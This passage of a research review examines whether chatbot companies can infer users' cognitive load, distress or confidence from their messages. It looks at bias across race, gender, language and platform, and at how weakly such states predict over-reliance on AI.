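Poquet and colleagues' experiment suggests that prompts reveal little about cognitive load. A researcher classified each of the students' 564 prompts as active, if the student directed the work, or passive, as in "Write me a 300-word synthesis". The students then rated their load on the NASA-TLX, and the ratings did not differ significantly between groups with different numbers or kinds of prompts. The seven heaviest users sent 25 prompts on average and wrote only 2% of their essays themselves, yet they gave the highest average rating for mental demand (3.57, compared with 3.18 for students with high prior knowledge who used the chatbot least). The groups were so small that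 the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but the results don't support the idea that people who delegate more feel less burdened.

Prompts were also an unreliable guide to how much work the students handed over, because a student can ask for a complete essay and then use little of it. One group wrote almost only passive prompts (96%) but produced 61% of their essays themselves. Another group wrote more active prompts (36%) but produced only 24% of their essays themselves.

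The length of a request depends partly on what the AI already knows. In *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), users spoke an average of 57 words to an assistant that could follow their gaze, compared with 83 to the control version. They rated mental demand slightly lower with the gaze-aware assistant, but the difference was not significant. They probably said less because they did not have to describe what they were looking at. Similarly, a chatbot user can write "Now the other one" mid-conversation because the earlier messages supply the context.

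The task also influences how people write prompts. *What the submission does not show* (2026), a study of students' mathematical work with chatbots, points out that single-session research can't separate a person's prompting style from the effect of the task. Following the same people across several tasks would help, because a monitor could then compare a user's short prompts with that user's normal style. The monitor would still need to know how hard each task was.

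### Load estimates from conversations with AI

Lepine and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to estimate load from chat transcripts. They had 34 finance professionals value a company with help from GPT-4o, and divided the work into many subtasks. Their score for intrinsic load adds up seven features of a subtask's complexity. Experts rated some of the subtasks, and an AI extended their ratings to the rest. The score depends on the subtask and not the person, so a beginner and an expert who mention the same subtask get the same score.

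Their main score for extraneous load measures how poorly the chatbot's answers match the subtasks the user raised. The software uses a map of financial concepts to detect answers that sound relevant but belong to another part of the work. Higher scores were clearly associated with lower-quality finished work (a standardized coefficient of about −0.48, compared with −0.15 for intrinsic load).

The link with quality shows that the score captures something important about the conversation, but that may not be load. An answer about the wrong subtask may lead to worse work simply because it contains little the user needs. Lepine and colleagues call their scores proxies for load, not direct measurements. They validated the extraneous score against readability formulas and a language model's estimate of load. Both also come from text, so neither is an independent criterion. Lepine and colleagues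 reasoned that repeated questionnaires would have disrupted the work they wanted to study.

*Prism* (2026) instead recorded the brain activity of 20 people while they worked with four chat models, and also measured the time they took and the length of the conversations. It used the recordings to compare the models and did not infer load from the users' wording.

None of these studies of AI conversations checked a load score computed from users' own wording against an independent measure of load. Poquet and colleagues came closest. They compared the number and kind of prompts with effort ratings and found no significant relationship. Researchers could test such a score directly by giving the same people easy and hard versions of several tasks and asking them to rate their effort after each one. To pass, the score would have to track changes in a person's ratings, even among tasks on the same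 topic.

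## Whether the measures hold across people, languages and kinds of writing

Most studies so far tested a measure on one group of people writing one kind of text. A chatbot company would apply the same measure to all its users, who differ in background and language and write about everything from tax forms to breakups. Their scores are comparable only if people in the same mental state get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to, a property psychologists call measurement invariance.

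The invented figures below show how a group's habits of speech can be mistaken for distress. The score is the share of "I" words in a person's messages.

| Group | Calm members | Very distressed members |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% |
| B (says "I" more often) | 7% | 9% |
| C (says "I" more often, whatever the mood) | 7% | 7% |

A monitor that flags everyone at 7% or above would flag only the very distressed members of group A, but every member of groups B and C. Even if distress were equally common in all three, the monitor would report far more of it in B and C. A developer who can identify the members of group B can correct for this by comparing them only with each other. No correction helps with group C, because its members' scores contain no information about distress.

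### Race and the markers of depression

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, found a pattern like that of group C among Black Facebook users in the United States. The 868 participants filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their status updates. Half were Black and half were White, and the two groups were similar in age and gender balance. White participants used more "I" words the more depressed they were. Black participants used more "I" words overall, but how often they used them had no relation to how depressed they were. The use of "I" words varied by a similar amount in both groups, so a lack of variation among Black participants doesn't explain the missing correlation.

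The results for negative emotions were less one-sided. Across the whole sample, 23 negative-emotion topics (sets of words that tend to occur together) were related to depression. For five of them, including self-criticism and worthlessness, the link appeared only among White participants. For the other 18, the link did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Rai and colleagues also trained models to predict depression scores, using similar amounts of text from each group. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual scores.

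| Training texts and method | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White, word and topic counts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black, word and topic counts | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| White, embeddings | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Black, embeddings | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The best model explained 15% of the variance among White participants and less than 2% among Black participants. Training on text from Black participants, a common way to try to close such a gap, made no difference.

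Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, questions these results because models usually do best on people like those they were trained on, yet the models trained on Black participants' texts did better on White participants. Wang objects that Rai and colleagues leave out the sample sizes needed to explain this anomaly. However, the published p-values fit test groups of about 434 people each. In groups that size, chance could easily produce the difference between 0.20 and 0.13, but not the difference between 0.39 and 0.13. Wang's stronger objection is that Rai and colleagues took embeddings from a small, older language model without training it further, so a better method might find signs of depression that theirs missed.

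The gap may also depend on the setting. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, points out that Facebook posts are public, and that people who face prejudice may talk about mental illness only in private. Private settings could include conversations with chatbots, which people see as less judgmental. If so, the gap might be smaller in chatbot logs. De Freitas also suggests that newer language models may understand Black writers better because they have seen more of their writing. The Facebook data provide no evidence for either idea. To test them, researchers would need private messages and questionnaire scores from matched groups. Comparing a language model's ratings with those of human coders would not be enough, since the coders might miss the same signs.

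The link between depression and other dictionary categories also seems to depend on race. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) examined swearing and anger words, which earlier studies had linked to depression. In one dataset, depressed users differed from the comparison group in these categories only if they were White, and in another, no group showed a difference.

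Such patterns make regional statistics hard to interpret. Mayor and Bietti (2023), in *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*, counted words linked to depression, including "I" words, in about 30 million tweets from 1,069 US counties. These words were more common in deprived counties and in counties with larger ethnic minorities. Some of the difference probably reflects real distress, because hardship can cause depression and the word counts also predicted later health outcomes. But if Black Americans say "I" more often whether or not they are depressed, part of the link with ethnicity comes from speech habits, and county averages can't show how much.

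### Gender in a crisis chat

In the German crisis chat for young people described in *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, "I" words made up 11.6% of the words users wrote. The share was 0.90 percentage points higher for female users than for male users, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. It was 0.98 points higher for users whom counselors recorded as "diverse", a category that included nonbinary users, than for male users. If the shares for male and female users are normally distributed with the same spread, a cutoff that flags 16% of male users would flag about 26% of female users.

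Female users may have been more distressed, or they may write about themselves more at any level of distress. The study can't separate these explanations, because counselors recorded symptoms from what users told them in the same chats. A measure based on negative emotion words would differ less between the sexes. The share of these words was only 0.12 percentage points higher for female users, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

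### Languages that leave out "I"

A count of "I" words also depends on grammar. Chinese and Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence when it is clear from context, so they can write at length about their own feelings with few pronouns.

*Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts of 789 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, with their scores on a depression questionnaire. "I" words had a weak correlation with depression that was not statistically significant after correction for the 117 word categories tested, and the best model did not use them. Lyu and colleagues mention that Chinese writers can drop the subject of a sentence and sometimes use "I" to express closeness to the reader. The Chinese recordings that Yeh and colleagues analyzed also lacked the pattern found in English.

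Words for mental pain, taken from a Chinese dictionary about suicide, did better, with a correlation of 0.19 that remained significant after correction. Adding this dictionary and three others about morality and culture to the Chinese version of LIWC raised the correlation between predicted and actual depression from 0.26 to 0.33. The improvement may be partly an artifact, because Lyu and colleagues chose the categories by checking which ones improved predictions for the same users. Still, word lists written for a language and its culture seem a better starting point than a marker borrowed from English.

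Another option is to translate the texts. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (Min, Yeum and colleagues, 2025) used 304 interviews recorded over a year with 92 Korean patients with bipolar disorder. Software transcribed the patients' speech and translated it into English, and LIWC then counted the words. More severely depressed patients used more words about death and negative emotions. But Korean speakers leave out many pronouns that a translation program then has to supply, so a count of "I" in the English text partly measures the program's guesses.

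Min and colleagues report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their models reached 0.76 for identifying recordings from moderately or severely depressed patients and 0.70 for detecting a relapse since the last visit. Both models combined voice with words, so these figures do not show how much the translated words contributed. The relapse result is also based on only 24 relapses. The recordings were of psychiatric interviews, which invite people to talk about how they feel.

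### What a translated dictionary keeps

Researchers can also translate the dictionary instead of the texts. Van der Vegt, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the Grievance Dictionary*, ran about 5,500 terms from the English threat-assessment dictionary through Google Translate. Native speakers checked the results and corrected only about 1% of the German terms and 6% of the Dutch and Italian ones, so single words kept their meaning fairly well. Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the words of a category tend to occur in the same texts, varied much more.

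| Category | English | Dutch | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperation | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Frustration | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Loneliness | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Suicide | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Van der Vegt and colleagues advise caution with several Italian categories, whose words may reflect a different concept or several concepts at once. Text length could also explain the low Italian values. The two Dutch collections averaged about 250 and 1,400 words per text, the German ones 420 and 40, and the Italian ones 26 and 32. Two words from the same category rarely both appear in a 30-word text, whatever the language. The low values may therefore reveal little about the translation, but they suggest similar problems with chatbot prompts, which are often just as short.

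The translated categories correlated with related LIWC categories. For example, Italian words for desperation had a correlation of 0.55 with LIWC's sadness words. But agreement between two similar word lists is weak evidence of validity. None of the three translations has been compared here with what writers said they felt, so a developer would still have to make that comparison in each language.

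### From one platform to another

Models trained on social media lose accuracy when applied elsewhere. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) tested depression classifiers on platforms other than the ones they were trained on and found a "substantial loss" of accuracy. They also identified confounding factors that can make such classifiers seem more accurate than they are.

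Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four language models on 35,556 posts to classify text as depression, anxiety, stress or normal, then tested them on text from other sources. The AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 on other posts from the same collection. On Reddit comments, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 for the three models that had not already been trained on those comments. On tweets, it fell to about 0.60.

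The labels and text length changed along with the platform. The Reddit and Twitter data had labels for emotions, so Pall and Yadav counted sad posts as depression and angry ones as stress. The texts averaged 14 and 19 words, compared with 118 in the original collection. The drop therefore overstates the effect of the platform alone, but a developer who applied such a model to chatbot prompts would probably face all three changes.

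Pall and Yadav tried two remedies. On tweets, the models' stated probabilities were off by about 50 percentage points on average. Rescaling them removed 88% of the error across platforms, but did not make the models better at telling cases apart. Further training on 625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets raised the AUC by 0.22 on average. Part of that gain must have come from learning what the new labels meant. Even so, a chatbot developer might benefit from collecting a few hundred prompts whose writers have rated their own mood.

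Measures often transfer poorly because they were built on weak evidence of who has the condition. According to *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025), some researchers count people as depressed because they belong to a depression forum or have written "I have depression". *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) examined three common shortcuts of this kind. Models trained on them did well on more data of the same kind but poorly on actual patients.

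Even within one platform, a measure that works on one dataset can do worse on another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, describe three Reddit datasets that differ in the forums and periods they cover and in how researchers identified depressed users. They note that performance tends to drop significantly between such datasets.

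Restricting what a model may learn is more promising. The models in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) had to base their predictions on symptoms from the PHQ-9. In tests across three social media datasets, they transferred substantially better than a standard language model. This makes sense because a model that looks for symptoms such as trouble sleeping, which can appear on any platform, relies less on the slang of a particular forum.

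### Comparing regions

Dictionary scores can point in the wrong direction when used to compare places. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.73 million survey responses, using averages for 1,208 US counties. Counties whose tweets contained more of LIWC's positive emotion words tended to have residents who were less satisfied with their lives (a correlation of −0.21).

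Much of the error came from three words, "lol", "love" and "good", which made up about a quarter of all matches and were more common in counties with lower incomes and well-being. Removing them changed the correlation between the positive emotion score and happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Jaidka and colleagues found these words by examining the errors in the same data, so removing them might help less in other data. Negative emotion words correlated with well-being in the expected direction even without this correction.

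Methods that learn from whole sentences or from survey answers also gave results in the expected direction. A model trained directly on the counties' survey results did best, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. Versions built on tweets from 2012 and 2013 were only slightly less accurate for 2015 and 2016. However, no method predicted worry well, and worry is the survey measure closest to the distress a monitor would be used to detect.

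Results for whole counties also differ from results for individuals. Among 2,321 Facebook users who answered the same survey questions, LIWC's positive emotion score had a correlation of 0.04 with well-being, and the correlations for the trained methods were below 0.25. A company that compares average scores between countries would have the same problem as with US counties, because its users in different countries favor different words.

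### Commands, pasted text and role-play

Chatbot prompts differ from social media posts in ways that affect every method. Many are commands, which in English have no stated subject. The same person in the same mood could write "Shorten this email", which contains no "I" words, or "I need you to shorten this email", where one word in seven is "I".

People use chatbots for many kinds of writing, and *Context is Important in Depressive Language* (2024) notes that one person's linguistic markers can vary with context. For example, a job application contains far more "I" words than a question about a spreadsheet, so a monitor would have to compare the application with the user's other personal writing.

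Messages can also contain text the user did not write. For example, if a user pastes in a customer's 480-word complaint, in which 5% of the words are negative, and adds a neutral 20-word request for a reply, the message scores 4.8% even though the user wrote no negative words. Averaged embeddings have the same problem, since nearly all the tokens come from the complaint. A developer can instruct a language-model rater to ignore pasted text, but the rater may fail to identify it. This instruction can also exclude pasted text that the user did write, such as a diary entry.

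Role-play makes a user's mental state even harder to measure, because the user is writing a fictional character's feelings. A novelist drafting a scene with a chatbot may type pages of first-person despair while enjoying the work. Developers can exclude such conversations, as Nguyen and colleagues did with role-play transcripts, but they may then miss people who talk about their own troubles through a character.

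### Text that an AI has polished

Some of the text that users paste into a chatbot will already have been rewritten by an AI. Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Keepers*, had three language models rewrite texts by people whose personality, empathy, moral values or demographics were known. In one example, "I feel a little relieved and tired" became "I feel a mixture of relief and fatigue". The meaning is nearly the same, but a dictionary that lists "tired" and not "fatigue" would detect tiredness only in the original. Classifiers trained on the original texts were slightly less accurate on the rewritten ones, but the difference was usually not significant.

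A larger follow-up, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), found a more consistent loss. The classifiers' F1 scores fell by about 6 percentage points on average, which was a large share of their advantage over random guessing because they were not far above it to begin with. For personality, F1 was 0.66 on the original texts, 0.60 on the rewritten ones and 0.51 for random guesses, so rewriting removed about 39% of the advantage. The loss was 36% to 52% for the other traits, except for age group, where it was about 85%.

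The classifiers also erred more often in one direction, overestimating the age of people whose texts had been rewritten and, on most measures, underestimating their empathy. If more users polish their writing each year, an average score could drift even though the users themselves have not changed.

Some dictionary markers still correlated with personality traits after rewriting, including negative emotion words, the marker closest to distress. The correlation between negative emotion words and neuroticism, a tendency to experience unpleasant emotions, was 0.19 before rewriting and 0.20 after. Sourati and colleagues describe many other links as erased, but some of them barely changed. For instance, the correlation between pronouns and extraversion fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant.

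These experiments used older models, such as GPT-3.5, and measured lasting traits instead of current moods. They also gave the models neutral instructions. Someone who asks an AI to make an angry email sound calm is asking it to remove the emotional words, so the loss could be much greater than in the experiments.

### Users who match the chatbot's style

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's way of speaking. If chatbot users do this too, a company could change its users' distress scores just by giving the chatbot a warmer tone.

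Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, tested whether a chatbot's tone affects how people write to it. In the study, 312 people asked a chatbot for directions on a map. The chatbot was friendly and encouraging with a randomly chosen half of them, and brief and direct with the others. Its tone had no detectable effect on the length or general style of users' messages, or on their use of positive words.

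Within conversations, however, the chatbot's use of some word categories was correlated with the user's. The more "I" words the chatbot used, the more the user tended to use (a correlation of 0.29). For emotion words, the correlation was 0.42 with the direct chatbot and 0.24 with the friendly one. These correlations don't show who influenced whom, because the chatbot was also responding to the user. When Derner and colleagues combined the two groups, the correlation for emotion words fell to 0.15. It should have risen if the friendly chatbot's warmer language had made its users write more emotionally. The chatbot may have matched the users' language, or both may have reacted to how the task was going.

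This is reassuring for short, practical conversations, but the task lasted at most eight minutes and gave people little reason to talk about themselves. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening for months might adapt more. A company could test this the next time it changes the chatbot's tone by giving the new version to a random half of users and asking a sample from each half to rate their mood. If text scores differed between the halves but mood ratings did not, the new tone would have changed how users write but not how they feel.

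## Whether a user's mental state predicts over-reliance

Text gives only a rough idea of what a user feels. Even a monitor that could measure every user's confidence, mental load and distress without error would need evidence that people in a particular state over-rely on AI more than others do.

### Confidence in oneself

People who doubt their own answer are more likely to follow an AI's advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants had first given a different answer from the AI's. They had rated their confidence in their own answer from 1 to 5. Each additional point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58 (interval 0.45 to 0.75). If people who rated their confidence 3 switched half the time, those who rated it 1 would switch about 75% of the time and those who rated it 5 about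 25%.

This relationship is strong, although the sample was small and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. But it concerns reliance in general, which is often sensible for someone who knows little about a subject. The analysis held constant whether the AI was right, so it does not show that unsure people are especially likely to accept wrong advice.

Over-reliance may depend more on whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), 94 people judged from short profiles whether 20 individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated how sure they were, saw an AI's prediction and gave a final answer. The researchers computed each participant's calibration error, which is roughly the gap between their average confidence and how often they were right. Someone who is 90% sure on average but right 60% of the time has an error of about 30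 points. Calibration error correlated at 0.34 with over-reliance and at 0.40 with under-reliance, which here means giving a wrong final answer despite correct advice.

Differences in skill may explain part of the link with over-reliance. The study used the older way of counting over-reliance, which includes wrong answers that participants would have given anyway. People who are bad at the task give more of these answers, and they also tend to have larger calibration errors because the confidence scale started at 50%. The AI was wrong in only five of the 20 cases, so each person's over-reliance rate is imprecise. A later experiment in the same paper improved people's calibration but did not reduce over-reliance.

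A monitor could not easily measure a user's calibration, because ordinary conversations have no answer key for checking how often the user is right.

### Confidence in the AI

Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself seem to affect critical thinking in opposite ways. In a 2025 survey, Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. According to Akgun and Toker's summary in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), people reported less critical thinking when they were confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were confident that they could do it themselves or could evaluate the AI's output. General trust in generative AI made no significant difference.

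An accountant who is sure of her own figures and a beginner who is sure of the chatbot's may therefore both sound confident, but the accountant is more likely to check the answer. However, the survey measured critical thinking by asking workers about it and did not record whether they accepted wrong output. People who believe they checked an answer carefully may still have missed an error.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, measured decisions instead. Their 407 participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for flood barriers in a fictional city. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. Most of those who had approved the budget now rejected it. Trust in the assistant predicted reliance on it, but participants who rated their AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more even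 though they trusted its competence less. The scenario had no right answer, so the experiment measured reliance but not over-reliance. Participants rated their trust after the second decision, and some may have trusted the assistant more because it had already persuaded them.

Reliance can also change without a detectable change in people's self-confidence. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI that sometimes declined to give advice. Users with low perceived expertise became less likely to accept the advice it did give, but there was no sign that users' confidence in their own initial answers had changed (p = 0.76). A monitor that tracked only self-confidence would have missed this drop in acceptance.

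### How taking advice changes confidence

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) studied people's confidence before and after they saw advice. Its 200 participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and could ask an AI for advice. People asked for advice more often when they had less confidence in themselves and more confidence in the AI.

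In a second experiment, researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would receive advice. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Confidence is therefore partly a result of using AI, and may also be a cause of it.

The advice was also missing a key planning step, which the researchers had removed. People who asked for the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed important information. An alarm triggered by self-doubt would be most likely to flag these people before they saw the advice. Because the advice had made them feel more capable, the alarm could then stop flagging them just as they accepted an incomplete plan.

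### Cognitive load as a cause and a result

High cognitive load could make people less careful. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) cites research by Ackerman showing that when a reasoning problem took longer to solve, people lowered their standards and gave answers they were less sure of. Similarly, a user who has spent an hour checking a long AI report might accept a paragraph they would have questioned at the start. However, according to the paper, the effect on reliance on AI remains unclear.

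Relying on AI can also reduce mental load. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), frequent users in Lee and colleagues' survey reported less mental effort and described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". The same paper cites a study of brain activity during essay writing that suggests AI assistance reduces effort immediately. A student who hands over a whole essay may therefore be relaxed. However, the students who delegated most in Poquet and colleagues' experiment did not report less mental demand than the others.

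So load might be high just before someone over-relies on AI and low just afterwards, and an average over the whole conversation could hide both. To find out whether load causes over-reliance, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to work under time pressure or with a second task, then count how often each half accepts answers known to be wrong. Comparing easy questions with hard ones would not be enough, because people are more often wrong on hard questions and so have better reason to take advice.

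### Distress, loneliness and the two forms of over-reliance

Distress seems more closely related to emotional over-reliance than to task over-reliance. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use. Many used questionnaires that did not match their own definitions, so the reviewers regrouped the results by what the questions asked about.

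| What the questions asked about | What tended to go with higher scores |
|---|---|
| Compulsive use | Depression, loneliness, social anxiety, low self-esteem |
| Emotional dependence | Loneliness, social anxiety, worry about rejection in close relationships |
| Relying on AI for thinking and study | High expectations of AI, trust in AI, frustrated psychological needs |

Negative emotions about studying were linked to the last kind of reliance only indirectly, through higher expectations of what AI could do. One study found that students with more confidence in their academic abilities relied on AI more, the opposite of what experiments on advice-taking suggest. More than half of the 37 studies used university students and 17 came from China, so the pattern may differ in other populations.

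Some of the correlations with distress may come from the questionnaires themselves. One scale includes an item about whether people would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT. Another has items that overlap with a measure of anxiety about AI. An anxious person may agree with such items more readily than a calm person who uses AI in the same way.

The relationship can also be weak. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, students who screened positive for anxiety scored 23.8 on a chatbot dependence scale, compared with 20.7 for the others. This difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, so anxiety status explains about 2% of the variance in dependence scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a random student who screened positive would score higher than one who did not about 58% of the time. The difference for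 depressive symptoms was similar in size but not statistically significant.

Most of these studies questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether distress came before dependence. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, assessed 22 empirical studies of chatbot use and concluded that none supported a firm causal model. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents provides better evidence about timing. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, it found that anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This makes distress more plausible as an early warning sign. But the dependence scale was adapted from one for smartphone addiction, and another problem, such as trouble at home, could have caused both the distress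 and the dependence.

Even a correct prediction would not show that chatbot use is harming a lonely person. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions tended to report higher well-being, and this link was strongest among the loneliest. Other studies it cites link intensive companion use to lower well-being, especially among people with little support from others.

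### A four-week randomized trial

A randomized trial can separate some causes from correlations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of chatbot form and conversation topic. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. Participants either chose their own topics or received a daily topic, which was personal for some (such as what they were grateful for) and impersonal for others (such as how history shaped technology).

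Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The table shows regression coefficients for two of these outcomes at the end of the trial, adjusted for earlier scores. A positive coefficient means a higher final score.

| Comparison | Randomly assigned? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | Yes | 0.03 | −0.06 |
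| Neutral voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| More time per day with the chatbot | No | 0.03 | 0.10 |

People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. A monitor that treated loneliness as a sign of dependence would have wrongly ranked the first group as more dependent. People who used the voice chatbots, by contrast, were both less lonely and less dependent than those who used text.

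The amount of personal or emotional conversation was not a consistent sign of dependence either. People who used text shared problems and sought support more often than people who used voice, and were also more dependent. But people assigned to discuss personal matters each day were less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

Participants chose how much time to spend with the chatbot. Those who spent more were lonelier and more dependent at the end, but they may have talked to it more because they were becoming lonely or dependent. The direction of the link between trust and dependence (a coefficient of 0.13) is also unclear, because Fang and colleagues measured trust at the end of the trial.

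The differences between the randomized groups are also not purely experimental, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for daily time with the chatbot, which itself depended on the condition. People who chose their own topics spent 6.0 minutes a day with it, compared with 5.1 minutes for those with personal topics. If free choice made people more dependent partly by keeping them talking longer, the adjustment removes that part of the effect.

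The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chatbot use in general makes people more or less lonely. Few participants seem to have been strongly dependent, since the average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The results therefore provide little evidence about the small number of users whom a monitor would most need to find.

### Less distress among people who rely more

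In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) found that people who rely heavily on AI were less distressed than others, based on a distress score computed from text. A distress alarm would work only if they were more distressed. The researchers also developed a six-question scale, the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI), with three questions about closeness to language models and three about reliance on them. One closeness question asks whether people would feel dismay if their conversations with the AI suddenly stopped.

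The researchers surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, of whom 521 had used a language model. Participants also listed ten words for emotions they had felt. A program called DASentimental turned these words into scores for depression, anxiety and stress. After the researchers excluded people with invalid answers, 397 remained.

| Text-derived score | Correlation with closeness | Correlation with reliance |
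|---|---|---|
| Depression | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Anxiety | Not significant | −0.11 |
| Stress | −0.13 | −0.15 |

These figures are Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of people. It is the share of pairs in which the more distressed person relies more, minus the share in which that person relies less. A value of −0.15 means the more distressed person relied less in 57.5% of pairs and more in 42.5%, leaving out ties. If the scores were normally distributed, the significant results would correspond to ordinary correlations of about −0.17 to −0.23, which would explain about 3% to 5% of the variance.

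With a correlation of −0.2 between distress and reliance, an alarm that flagged the 10% of users with the highest distress scores would do worse than chance. Only about 5% of the flagged users would be among the 10% who rely on AI most, compared with 10% of users picked at random.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the paper sometimes describes the word task as listing emotions felt over the past month and sometimes as listing feelings about using language models. If participants wrote about using AI, those who liked it would naturally have chosen more pleasant words, and their low distress scores would be weak evidence about the rest of their lives. However, people with higher trust in language models also scored lower on a separate neuroticism questionnaire, so the negative relationship is probably not just a product of the word task.

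The reliance score doesn't measure over-reliance either, and people with high scores may simply be satisfied users. Agreeing with the statement "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" raises the score, although a person who keeps the last word may be relying on AI sensibly. De Duro and colleagues suspect that many participants responded only to the first half of the statement.

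This could explain why other studies found more distress among people with high dependence scores. Many of their questionnaires measured loss of control and discomfort without AI, while TILLMI mostly measures trust and comfort. Distressed people may be more prone to compulsive use yet trust AI less in general. De Duro and colleagues also suggest that trust in AI might reduce distress, but a one-time survey cannot test this. Distress scores would be hard for a monitor to interpret, because the same score could indicate more of one kind of reliance and less of another.

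### Whether bonds with chatbots are attachment or addiction

Researchers also disagree about what high scores for dependence mean. Impram, Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of chatbots and social robots, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. They found that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies did not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct addiction.

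In psychology, a person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing it despite harm. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening for reassurance may meet neither definition.

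Other researchers consider addiction a suitable term. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study that found some people had developed addictive patterns of chatbot use that affected their daily lives. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) argue that behavioral addiction is a useful framework for intensive chatbot use, partly because of clinical observations of vulnerable people. Such cases can show that serious harm occurs, but Impram and colleagues reviewed whether research has established a general condition. Their 12 studies were not exhaustive, and a lack of proof in them does not mean that nobody is addicted.

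Emotional over-reliance is broader than addiction, and a given mental state may predict some forms of it better than others. Loneliness, for example, might predict a wish for company quite well but predict loss of control poorly.

### Multiplying the links

The weakness of each link matters more when a monitor has to combine them. Suppose a text score has a correlation of 0.25 with distress, about what anxiety words reached in Yeh and colleagues' English interviews. Suppose also that distress has a correlation of 0.30 with over-reliance, which is more than twice the figure for anxiety and chatbot dependence among the students. If the text score is related to over-reliance only through distress, its correlation with over-reliance is

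0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075

The score would explain about 0.6% of the variance in over-reliance (0.075² = 0.0056). The table shows how this percentage changes with the quality of the text score. Its last column assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the monitor flags the 10% of users with the highest scores.

| Correlation of text with distress | Correlation of text with over-reliance | Variance explained | Flagged users who are among the 10% who over-rely most |
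|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 4.4% | 18% |
| 1.00 (perfect measurement) | 0.30 | 9% | 22% |

Picking users at random would give 10%. Even a perfect measure of distress would therefore be wrong about 78% of the users it flagged.

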